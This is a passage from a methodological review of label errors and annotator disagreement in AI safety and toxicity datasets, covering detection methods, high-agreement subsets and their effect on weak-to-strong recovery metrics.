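An algorithmic search for label errors can miss mistakes that come from a habit annotators share, such as marking every prompt that mentions a knife as unsafe. A model trained on three quarters of the data will learn that rule and apply it to the rest. It might give a question about carving a chicken a 0.95 probability of being unsafe, so the search would not flag the wrong label. Using out-of-sample probabilities keeps the item itself out of the model's training data, but the same habit still affects the labels the model trains on.

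Ambiguous items cause a different problem, since they have no true class. Suppose a dataset contains 100 prompts like the parent's, each labelled by one annotator, and three in four annotators consider such prompts unsafe. About 75 will be labelled "unsafe" and 25 "safe". A model that has learned this pattern well gives every prompt a probability of about 0.75 of being unsafe, which is over the threshold of 0.72. The algorithm then reports the 25 "safe" labels as errors and accepts the other 75. Applying its corrections turns a three-to-one split of opinion into 100 identical labels. If annotators were evenly split, the probabilities would be near 0.5 and the prompts would drop out of the table. The scaling step would then assign them the same error rate as the items that stayed in.

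Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) show in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that human label errors are much harder to find than artificial ones. They took tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech and replaced up to 20% of the labels. Some replacements were random, and others came from annotators who had disagreed with the final label. Random errors stood out because a model trained on the data gave them very low probabilities, but the probabilities of human errors overlapped far more with those of correct labels. The model also learned the human errors. Adding more errors of the more realistic kinds made it worse on clean test labels, though it appeared to improve on test labels with the same kind of errors.

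Chong and colleagues also propose a simpler detector. They fine-tune a pretrained language model on the task and sort the items by the model's loss, which is high when the given label has a low probability. With two labels, this produces the same order as sorting by the margin, so any improvement has to come from a better model. Adding confident learning to the language model helped little or not at all.

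### How well the flags hold up

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller brought this kind of search to wide attention with their 2021 audit of ten well-known image, text and audio test sets, none of which was a safety dataset. They had five crowd workers review each flagged item, except in the largest datasets, where they used a sample of the flagged items. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, the reviews confirmed 51% of the flags and implied an error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for doodles.

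The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody read the unflagged items. In a separate review of ImageNet, a large image collection, reviewers who did not know which images the algorithm had flagged rejected 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. That would put ImageNet's error rate near 20%, compared with the 6% found from the flagged labels alone.

Many of the confirmed errors may be ambiguous items. The workers rejected 725 of IMDb's 1,310 flagged labels, but a majority agreed on a replacement for only 173. Chong and colleagues repeated this check after noticing that some workers answered implausibly fast. With stricter controls, agreement between workers rose from 0.13 to 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This time the workers rejected 541 labels and agreed on a replacement for 183. IMDb's estimated error rate therefore falls from 2.9% to 2.2%, or to 0.7% if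 an error counts only when a majority agrees on the correction.

Recent results depend heavily on the dataset. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on versions of CIFAR-10 with known label errors, some made by people and some artificial. Between 92% and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. CIFAR-10 consists of images of things like cats and trucks, and most have a clear correct label. Even so, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the method's flags on CIFAR-10 and the errors people recognise.

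Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, got a much worse result with confident learning on 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco company archives, sorted into categories such as "letter" and "memo". The original release had no category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria and had every page reviewed. By those criteria, 11.8% of the test labels are wrong. Confident learning estimated the rate at between 2% and 6%, and at its default settings found fewer than a quarter of the errors.

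Other figures in the audit suggest why. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the original test labels, so it must reproduce at least nine in ten of the wrong ones. Near-copies of many test pages in the training data probably helped it. A detector that has learned the errors this thoroughly is unlikely to flag them. Safety data that people labelled without a written definition of harm is probably more like these archives than like photos of objects such as trucks.

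### Nearest neighbours in safety data

Zhu and colleagues searched safety datasets for label errors with a method that involves no training on the labels. A ready-made language model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The algorithm then finds each item's nearest neighbours and compares their labels with its own to give it a score from 0 to 1. A "safe" item scores 0.24 if eight of its ten neighbours are labelled "unsafe", and 0.97 if only two are. The algorithm ranks the items within each label by score and flags the lowest.

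The number of labels the algorithm flags depends on an estimate of the error rate, which also comes from the neighbours. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, and neighbours always have the same true label. Two neighbours then have different labels only if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 18% of neighbouring pairs disagree, *e* must be 10%. When the two classes have different error rates, there are more unknowns, so Zhu and colleagues also count label combinations in groups of three neighbours.

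This calculation treats every disagreement between neighbours as a mistake by an annotator. But a harmful question followed by a refusal is close in wording to the same question followed by a partial answer, and the two should have different labels. The estimates for Civil Comments show that something is off. They imply that 30% of harmless comments carry the label "toxic", along with 77% of toxic ones. At least 30% of all comments would then have that label, but only about 14% do. The number of labels the algorithm actually flags is much lower:

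| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.82% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 5.40% |
| Civil Comments: obscene | 2.22% |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 2.35% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 5.74% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 4.39% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 3.95% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% |

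Zhu and colleagues report that they found and fixed label errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels across the eleven datasets. Seven of the datasets are different ratings of the same comments, so there are only five distinct sets of text. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain questions with chatbot replies, and the two Anthropic datasets contain conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a chatbot.

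Some of the flags are plainly right. In one BeaverTails item labelled "unsafe", a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant answers that this cannot be done legally. Other flags probably have more to do with how Zhu and colleagues built the datasets. They count a Civil Comments item as toxic if 30% of its annotators did, so a comment that most annotators found acceptable can still be labelled toxic. They also split the Red-Team conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange labelled harmful, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help.

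A flag may also reflect a different guideline rather than a label error. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives several reasons why a model applying a general safety policy will contradict BeaverTails. BeaverTails judges the question and answer together, so a harmful question with a proper refusal is safe, whereas many moderation policies would treat the question itself as a violation. Its annotators also agreed with each other only 81.68% of the time on whether an exchange was safe. With that much disagreement, a flag rate of 7% is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong.

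### Checking the flags by hand

For the toxicity ratings, Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators read 2,000 comments, 1,000 that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. The annotators rejected the original label on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones, so they judged flagged labels wrong about twice as often. They still agreed with the original label on the other 585 flagged comments.

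The results differ sharply by direction:

| Algorithm's suggestion | Annotators agreed | Annotators kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Change to "toxic" | 342 | 561 |
| Change to "non-toxic" | 73 | 24 |

The algorithm was usually right when it suggested changing a comment's label from toxic to non-toxic. But nine in ten of its suggestions were to change a label from non-toxic to toxic, and most of those were wrong. Applying all 1,000 suggestions without reading them would have raised the number of wrong labels among these comments from 415 to 585.

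Zhu and colleagues report that the algorithm caught 415 of 604 errors (68.7%), but half the comments in that sample were flagged, compared with fewer than 5% in the full dataset. If the flagged and unflagged samples are both representative, flagged errors make up about 2% of all labels (41.5% of 4.82%) and unflagged errors about 18% (18.9% of 95.18%). About 20% of the toxicity labels would then be wrong, and the algorithm would catch about one in ten of those errors.

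An error rate of 20% seems high, and it may partly reflect the 30% cut-off and comments on which reasonable people differ. The annotators had to choose between "toxic" and "non-toxic", so the check cannot distinguish label errors from ambiguous comments. Still, the error rate casts doubt on the claim that the algorithm saves about 90% of the human work of finding missed toxic comments. Zhu and colleagues calculated that saving by assuming that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled non-toxic. Their own check found 41.5 errors of either kind per hundred flagged comments and 18.9 per hundred unflagged ones, which implies a saving of a little over half.

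The changed labels seemed to help with training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original labels and on the changed ones, then scored them by F1, which combines how many of the toxic comments a model finds with how often its toxic labels are right. On the 2,000 comments, with human judgments settling the disputed labels, the changed labels raised BERT's score from 47 to 54 and GPT-2's from 41 to 55. However, the changed labels include many more toxic examples, and a model that learns to call more comments toxic can score higher on F1 even if many of those examples are mislabeled. Better training results therefore do not show that the individual corrections are right, which matters for a test set. Zhu and colleagues also tested on only the items where the original and changed labels agree, which is a kind of high-agreement subset.

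### When "less harmful" becomes "harmless"

The highest flag rate in the study, 15.11% for Anthropic's Harmless data, mostly reflects how Zhu and colleagues turned comparisons into labels, rather than annotators' mistakes. Crowd workers compared two versions of a conversation and said which was more harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair, labelling the more harmful version "harmful" and the other "harmless". If both versions are harmful, or both are harmless, one label is wrong even if the crowd worker compared them correctly.

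Splitting the pairs also causes problems for the nearest-neighbour method. The two versions usually differ only in the last reply, so each is likely to be among the other's nearest neighbours, and they always have opposite labels. This may be why the algorithm estimated that the original labels were no better than chance. BERT and GPT-2 models trained on those labels also performed at about chance, scoring 49.7% and 50.3% respectively. Without this dataset, the average flag rate falls from 6.16% to 5.3%.

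In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues examined what the preferred conversations contain. They first sorted 400 to settle on categories, then read about 4,200 more, a random tenth of the total. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant refused or explained why the request was harmful. In another 44.5%, the assistant did no harm because it failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowd workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

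Each pair produces two labels after splitting, so if 43.7% of pairs contain a harmful conversation that now counts as harmless, at least roughly 22% of all the labels are wrong. The 15% flag rate therefore overstates how often the crowd workers made mistakes and understates how many of the new labels are wrong.

The crowd workers had no definition of harm, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that some had treated a question about alphabet soup as an attempt to provoke a harmful reply. Without a definition, label errors in such data are hard to identify. A researcher who wants to use the data for a test of safe and unsafe replies first has to write a guideline that covers, among other things, replies that are harmless only because they are useless.

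*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same problem in two similar datasets by having GPT-4o-mini judge each reply in a pair separately. In SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe. Only 16% of the SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the Anthropic pairs had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one. But GPT-4o-mini judged 6.6% of Anthropic's preferred replies unsafe, compared with the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found harmful. The samples and criteria were different, so this does not show which judgment is better, but it does show how much the result can depend on the judge.

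### A vote of ten reward models

Detectors can also work on the pairs directly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, searched Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data with reward models, which give each reply a score. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the preference strength, which is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's, over the ten models. A negative average means that the models, on average, gave a higher score to the reply that the annotator rejected.

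About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on them. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator preferred a reply that only says it is a tough question, but the models strongly favoured the other reply, which gives practical advice (−5.86). Another pair, with two nearly interchangeable questions about a running routine as replies, averaged almost exactly zero. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 against a reply that offers one.

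Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs and compared its choices with the annotators', in groups of 500:

| Preference strength | Agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators |
|---|---|
| Highest | 0.956 |
| Near zero | 0.544 |
| Lowest | 0.164 |

This is more informative than a list of suspected errors, because it separates pairs where the models contradict the label from pairs where they have no clear preference. In the middle group, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than chance, as one would expect for ambiguous items. But a strength near zero can also mean that the replies are equally good, or that the models cannot distinguish a safe reply from an unsafe one.

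The 25% should not be read as an error rate, because a good part of it may be ordinary disagreement. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Most of the data is also about helpfulness, not safety, and the ten votes are far from independent, since all ten models learned from the same labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in the same data are noisy, and argues that such noise depends on the item as well as the class. The two estimates are too far apart for either to be a sound basis for correcting a PGR.

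Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained only on the weakest fifth of the pairs did worse than chance on the validation set, and that flipping those labels improved the models. They offer this as further evidence that the labels are wrong. But the weakest pairs are by definition the ones that go against the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained on them should do badly on a test that follows the pattern, whether the annotators were mistaken or held a minority view.

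### Detectors related to the models under test

Some researchers use the detector's preferences as ground truth. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the original labels of the helpful-and-harmless data, flipping the 25% that conflicted with the model's predictions, and using the result as ground truth in every later experiment. The paper justifies this by showing that a chatbot trained on the flipped labels did better than one trained on the originals. Like Zhu and colleagues' results, this is evidence about the labels' value as training data, not about whether each label in a test set is correct.

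Cleaning labels by confident learning with the large model is circular in a weak-to-strong experiment, because it trains that model on the dataset's own labels, which is also how the strong ceiling is made. The detector will tend to miss the errors that the ceiling has learned, which are the ones that make the PGR too low.

In the earlier test of 1,000 items with 100 wrong labels, the ceiling reproduced 60 of the errors, and a true PGR of 0.50 came out as 0.31. If the ceiling is also the detector, it can flag only the other 40. Suppose it flags all 40 with no false alarms, and the supervisor and student are right on 28 and 32 of them respectively, the same rates as on the other wrong labels. After the corrections, the supervisor scores 676, the student 764 and the ceiling 960. The PGR is (764 − 676) / (960 − 676), which is still 0.31 even though 40% of the errors have been fixed.

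False alarms can do more damage. Suppose that all 1,000 labels are right, and that a detector persuades the researcher to change 40 of them to match one model's mistakes. If each of the other two models had been right on half of those 40 items, their scores stay the same:

| Labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 700 | 800 | 900 | 0.50 |
| 40 changed to the student's wrong answers | 700 | 840 | 900 | 0.70 |
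| 40 changed to the ceiling's wrong answers | 700 | 800 | 940 | 0.42 |

In the second row, 40 of the student's mistakes now count as corrections of bad labels, so its recovery looks much better than it is. In the third, the ceiling's score rises and the student appears to fall further behind. Deleting the 40 items instead of relabelling them reduces the distortion, but the PGR is still 0.60 in one case and 0.45 in the other.

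This can happen even if the detector is not one of the tested models, because a larger or smaller version of a tested model, or one trained on similar data, may share many of its mistakes. GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues used as an outside judge, was also the strong student in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, and could hardly be a neutral judge of its own overrides. *Protect* (2025) describes a large-scale version of the same practice, in which a "teacher" model proposed new labels for publicly available safety datasets and the researchers checked samples of the changes. If a student came from the same family as the teacher, a test on those labels would partly measure how similar the two models are.

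Using human judgments both to find suspected errors and to correct them can reduce this circularity. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) starts with a language model's toxicity labels for discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A separate detector, trained on earlier human labels, predicts which of these labels are wrong, and human annotators, rather than the language model, decide every flagged case. However, nobody reviews the unflagged labels, and Zhu and colleagues estimated from their check that about nine in ten errors were in unflagged labels.

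## Studies with several annotators: high-agreement subsets and ambiguous items

If several people have labelled every item, a researcher can use their disagreements to find doubtful labels without relying on a model. The simplest approach is to grade the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling only on items where the annotators agree. To keep the disputed items, the researcher has to work out why people disagreed, and a few votes per item are rarely enough for that.

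### Building a high-agreement subset

The strictest rule for a high-agreement subset keeps an item only if every annotator gave it the same label. A looser rule sets a threshold, such as four votes out of five. When each item has only one human label, a researcher can compare label sources instead, for example by keeping items whose original label matches an algorithm's suggestion.

Keeping only the items on which all annotators agree is very effective at removing errors caused by slips. Suppose every item has a clear right answer, and each of three annotators independently gives the wrong one 10% of the time. A majority vote is then wrong on 2.8% of items. All three annotators agree on 73% of items and are all wrong on only 0.1%, so about one in 730 unanimous labels is wrong.

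Random labeling errors leave the PGR unchanged on average. Errors that the ceiling model can learn, such as marking every mention of a knife as unsafe, do distort it. Annotators who share that habit will mislabel the same prompts unanimously, so a high-agreement subset keeps these errors and can even contain a higher proportion of them. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong because of a shared habit and the unanimity rule removes 400 other items, the share of such errors rises from 2% to 3.3%.

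Zhu and colleagues built what they call consensus test sets by comparing the original labels with those from their nearest-neighbour algorithm, so the consensus is between a dataset and an algorithm, not between people. These are the accuracies of models trained on the original labels:

| Dataset | BERT, all test items | BERT, consensus items | GPT-2, all test items | GPT-2, consensus items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
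| BeaverTails | 88.4% | 91.6% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 79.3% | 82.1% | 81.5% | 84.3% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.7% | 48.0% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

The only score that fell was BERT's on the Harmless data, where the original labels were hardly better than chance. Both models' F1 scores also rose on all seven Civil Comments ratings.

If the algorithm removed 6.96% of the BeaverTails test items, the share it flagged in the whole dataset, then BERT matched the original label on only about 46% of the removed items, and GPT-2 on about 31%. Many wrong labels among those items would explain such low scores. However, the algorithm removes an item when similar items carry the other label, and a model trained on those similar items will tend to give the other label too. Part of the rise in accuracy would therefore have happened even if every removed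 label had been right.

Scoring only the consensus items also changes the gaps between models. On BeaverTails, BERT leads GPT-2 by 2.3 points on all items but by 1.3 on the consensus items. On SafeRLHF, GPT-2's lead shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.4. The PGR is a ratio of such gaps, so it can rise or fall when every model's score goes up.

A common test set helps separate the effect of cleaning the training labels from the effect of cleaning the test labels. When Zhu and colleagues graded each BERT model on the kind of labels it had trained on, the one trained on cleaned BeaverTails labels scored 3.7 points higher than the one trained on the originals. On the consensus items it scored only 0.4 points higher, so most of the apparent benefit of cleaning the training labels came from also cleaning the test labels.

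### Which items drop out

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) measured how much easier items are to classify when annotators agree on them. The researchers collected 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US elections and the Black Lives Matter movement, and had five crowd workers judge whether each was offensive. To keep out careless work, they mixed in tweets with known answers and discarded the labels of workers who got too many wrong. They then trained BERT on tweets where at least four workers had agreed, and tested it separately on tweets at each level of agreement.

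They also had five workers relabel 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive language, and rescored 81 of the submitted systems:

| Workers' votes | BERT's F1 on the new tweets | Average F1 of the OffensEval systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 0.574 | 0.656 |

Annotators agreed unanimously on three quarters of the OffensEval sample and split 3–2 on less than a tenth, which helps explain why most systems in the competition scored above 0.90.

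The new majority label differed from the competition's label on 75 tweets, half of which were among the 113 tweets with a 3–2 vote. The labels therefore differed on about one in three of the closely split tweets, compared with about one in 28 of the others. Low scores on the closely split tweets may come partly from unreliable labels and partly from the tweets being hard. Dropping these tweets removes both problems but doesn't show how much each contributed to the low scores.

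Keeping only unanimous items also removes a larger share of offensive tweets than of inoffensive ones. Workers were unanimous on half of the tweets that a majority called inoffensive, but on only a quarter of those that a majority called offensive. Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately included many tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed, so these proportions are not typical of Twitter, but another dataset shows the same imbalance.

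*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) covers harm to disabled people in chatbot replies. Two annotators from a team of four, all with experience of disability, judged each of 525 replies. They agreed on 382 and judged 17.5% of those harmful. A fifth person settled the other 143 and judged 57 of them (40%) harmful. A test limited to agreed replies would therefore leave out nearly half of the harmful ones.

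A high-agreement subset would also exclude some kinds of harm more than others. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and barely above chance on replies that pity disabled people. The fifth person was an expert in finding failures in AI models but had no experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the topic, so the count of 57 may be too low. Some of the 143 replies may also be ambiguous, because the fifth person had to call each one either harmful or safe.

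The danger in a weak-to-strong experiment is that the weak supervisor makes most of its mistakes on items that also divide annotators. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with a right answer. Annotators agree on 700 and split on the other 300 only because those items are hard.

| Items | Supervisor right | Student right | Ceiling right | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 agreed | 630 | 665 | 680 | 0.70 |
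| 300 split | 120 | 135 | 220 | 0.15 |
| All 1,000 | 750 | 800 | 900 | 0.33 |

The supervisor makes 250 mistakes, 180 of them on split items. The student appears to recover most of the gap on the high-agreement subset, but it recovers only a third of the gap on the whole test. The subset can also understate recovery. If the student had been right on 640 agreed items and 160 split ones, its PGR would be 0.20 on the subset and still 0.33 on the whole test. The subset's PGR is also less precise, because the ceiling gets only 50 more items right than the supervisor there, compared with 150 more on the whole test.

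In the theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, a student can correct a mistake when neighbouring items are labelled correctly. This gives some reason to expect the high-agreement subset to overstate recovery. If the supervisor is wrong on more than half of the split items, as in this example, and those items resemble one another, the neighbours of a mislabelled item will often have the same mistake.

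A high-agreement subset measures recovery on items that people find easy. That may be worth knowing, but researchers study weak supervision because of cases that people find hard to judge. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object to this kind of filtering because a model in use will still receive the items that the filter removed, and its users will still disagree about them.

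### What a split vote can show

With only three annotators, a split vote is weak evidence of anything. If each of them slips 10% of the time, the chance of a 2–1 vote on a perfectly clear item is

$$3(0.1)(0.9)^2 + 3(0.1)^2(0.9) = 0.243 + 0.027 = 0.27$$

If three annotators choose between two labels for a clear item, and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the chance that exactly one is wrong is 0.243, and the majority label is still right. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 0.027, and then the majority label is wrong. So 27% of clear items look disputed, and the majority label is wrong on a tenth of those. Annotators can also agree unanimously on an ambiguous item. If the population is evenly divided over an item, three annotators chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time.

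In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. The workers did not all agree on 48.7% of the training posts. A BERT model trained on majority labels matched about 80% of the labels on unanimous test posts but only 58% on split ones. Training on the vote proportions or modelling each annotator separately did not close this gap.

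Annotators split on 68% of the offensive posts, 51% of the hateful ones and 36% of the normal ones. A slip rate of 20% would be enough to produce that many split votes in total, but if slips were equally common everywhere, the splits would be spread evenly across the three labels. On 43% of the split test posts, annotators were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that people probably have different thresholds for what counts as hate.

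Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether the annotators had simply misread the posts. Each annotator had highlighted the words that justified their label. When two annotators chose different labels, the words they highlighted overlapped by at least half in 58% of pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The overlap was about as large for pairs who chose the same label. Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreements. Some annotators may still have clicked the wrong label or misunderstood what "hateful" means, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators per post are too few to separate noise from real differences.

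Many of these disputes would also disappear in a test with two labels. If "hateful" and "offensive" both count as unsafe, annotators who disagreed only about which of the two applied now agree. The share of split test posts then falls from about half to under 30%, which is close to what a 10% slip rate would produce. Before estimating how ambiguous a safety dataset is, researchers should therefore count the disagreements that remain under the labels the test will use.

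More annotators make close votes more informative. If ten annotators each slip 10% of the time, a clear item gets a 6–4 vote or worse only about once in 80 times, so a vote that close usually has some cause besides random slips. Extra votes help much less with interpreting lopsided results. If 10 out of 100 annotators dissent, a tenth of people may hold a different view, or everyone may slip one time in ten. Misleading items are a further problem because slips on them are not independent. If a question about killing a frozen program fools one hurried annotator, it will probably fool others.

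### Asking the same person again

Asking annotators the same question again helps distinguish differences of opinion from mistakes, because people should repeat an answer they believe but usually won't repeat a slip. This check changes the interpretation of an unusually rich set of safety judgments.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had used a language model to write versions of many requests at eleven levels of harm, and they chose mostly prompts from the middle levels. Ratings varied most from the middle of the range upwards. One of the contested prompts asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. A researcher or nurse could have a good reason to ask this, but someone at risk of self-harm could also ask it.

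Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues argue that the disagreement is systematic and that safety models should represent it instead of averaging it away. But the raters were told to use their own values, so the study cannot show how many prompts raters would still disagree on if they followed a written guideline.

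Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used the same ratings to check whether people agreed with themselves. Nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so they compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In another dataset, where people rated identical exchanges more than once, someone scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

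Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If evaluation labels depend this much on who stays in the pool, a fair number of overrides could switch from right to wrong without any change in the models. However, the filtered verdicts are not necessarily correct. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so removing inconsistent raters also removes a lenient group. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent, and three pairs of prompts are a small basis for judging anyone's reliability.

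### Asking for reasons

Having annotators label the same item again cannot reveal a mistake they make every time. Annotators who think they should judge the user's question, when they are supposed to judge the reply, will give the same wrong label each time. A written reason for the label would reveal the misunderstanding.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected such reasons for the language inference data described earlier. The four annotators' agreement was initially 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed each label whose annotator no longer accepted their own explanation for it. When they instead required at least two of the other three annotators to accept the explanation, agreement reached 0.69. Even then, an average of 1.28 labels per item remained. Much of the original disagreement was therefore error, but some of it remained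 after annotators reviewed their own labels and each other's.

The same data show which kinds of information are most useful for finding errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 different labels that the items had received from most to least suspicious, using several methods, and counted how many of the top 100 were errors by the authors' own later judgment:

| Basis for the ranking | Errors in the top 100 |
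|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| A model's predictions during training (best version) | 24 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the written reasons | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgment of the written reasons | 47 |

Votes from four trained annotators were more useful for finding errors than votes from 100 crowd workers, but the comparison favours the four because they also decided what counted as an error. Methods that rely on a model's predictions did worst, though they are the cheapest to apply to a large dataset. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the human judges, but unlike the prediction-based methods, it could read the reasons given for the labels. Even the best ranking placed only just over a third of all the errors in its top 100.

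For this procedure, each annotator spent about 26 hours writing labels and reasons and another 15 judging them, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item. That much work is practical for a test set of a few hundred prompts but not for a dataset the size of BeaverTails.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues propose a cheaper method that uses a limited number of repeat labels to remove slips from a whole dataset while keeping the remaining disagreement. They look for each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. Their main example is a version of Civil Comments with 1.8 million comments, which happens to contain 100,696 repeat labels.

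The method starts by estimating how often people depart from their primary label. If this happens with probability *p*, two labels by the same person differ when exactly one of them is a departure. The rate of self-contradiction *r* is therefore

$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Few comments have enough repeats for a separate estimate, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments with similar votes. On comments where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 0.176.

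The next step removes these departures from the vote. If a share *q* of the labels on a comment is "toxic", the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is

$$q^* = \frac{q-p}{1-2p}$$

For a comment with six "toxic" labels out of ten, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65. Slips push a vote towards an even split, so correcting for them turns 60–40 into about 65–35. If the formula gives one side a negative share, the method sets that share to zero and treats the annotators as unanimous.

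Finally, the method draws about ten new labels for each comment in the corrected proportions and grades the model against each one. The model can give only one answer, so on this comment it can agree with at most about 65% of people.

On the ordinary test, which has one label per comment, the best published model had an AUC of 0.95. Gordon and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical model that always gives the majority label would score 1.0 on the ordinary test but only 0.73 on the new one. The paper's headline fall from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore compares a real model on one test with an ideal model on the other. They also trained a real model and scored it on both tests, and its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

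The ideal model would have scored 0.70 with all the slips left in, so removing them made only a small difference. By this estimate, most of the disagreement over toxicity is stable. The result depends on the method used to estimate the slip rate, since a second method, based on patterns in which annotators tend to agree, gave 0.81. In the same analysis of a task with less room for opinion, choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses, the ideal model's accuracy was 99.7%.

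Gordon and colleagues checked the method directly on 2,662 cases where the same person had labelled a comment at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the primary label and found that the correction moved the ideal model's measured accuracy 27% of the way to its proper value, so most of the distortion remained.

A stable label can also be wrong. If an annotator misunderstood the guideline but applied that misunderstanding consistently, the method would treat their opinion as a primary label like any other. It removes the label errors that people would not repeat, but leaves repeated errors in the test alongside real differences of opinion.

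### Grading an override when annotators disagree

How to grade a disputed item depends on whether it has one right label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model with a version for each possibility. In the first, each item has a single true label, and annotators miss it because the item is hard, they generally lean towards one answer, or their attention lapses. In the second, each annotator has their own true label for the item and makes an error when they fail to express it.

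Chew and colleagues applied both versions to the language inference data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues. The odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others when the consensus label counted as the truth, but about a third lower when each annotator's own later judgment did. Many of the labels that look like errors by the consensus standard are therefore ones that the annotators who gave them still defend. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels and judgments in the same data.

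Those who treat disagreement as noise can argue that a safety policy has to produce a decision. A chatbot either helps the parent who wants to read a teenager's messages or it does not, and its developer can write a rule for such cases. On this view, an annotator whose label contradicts the rule has made an error, whatever the rule's merits, and adjudicators can eventually grade every override as a correction or a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings that give this position some support, since there is little reason to preserve an opinion that changes with the wording of the prompt.

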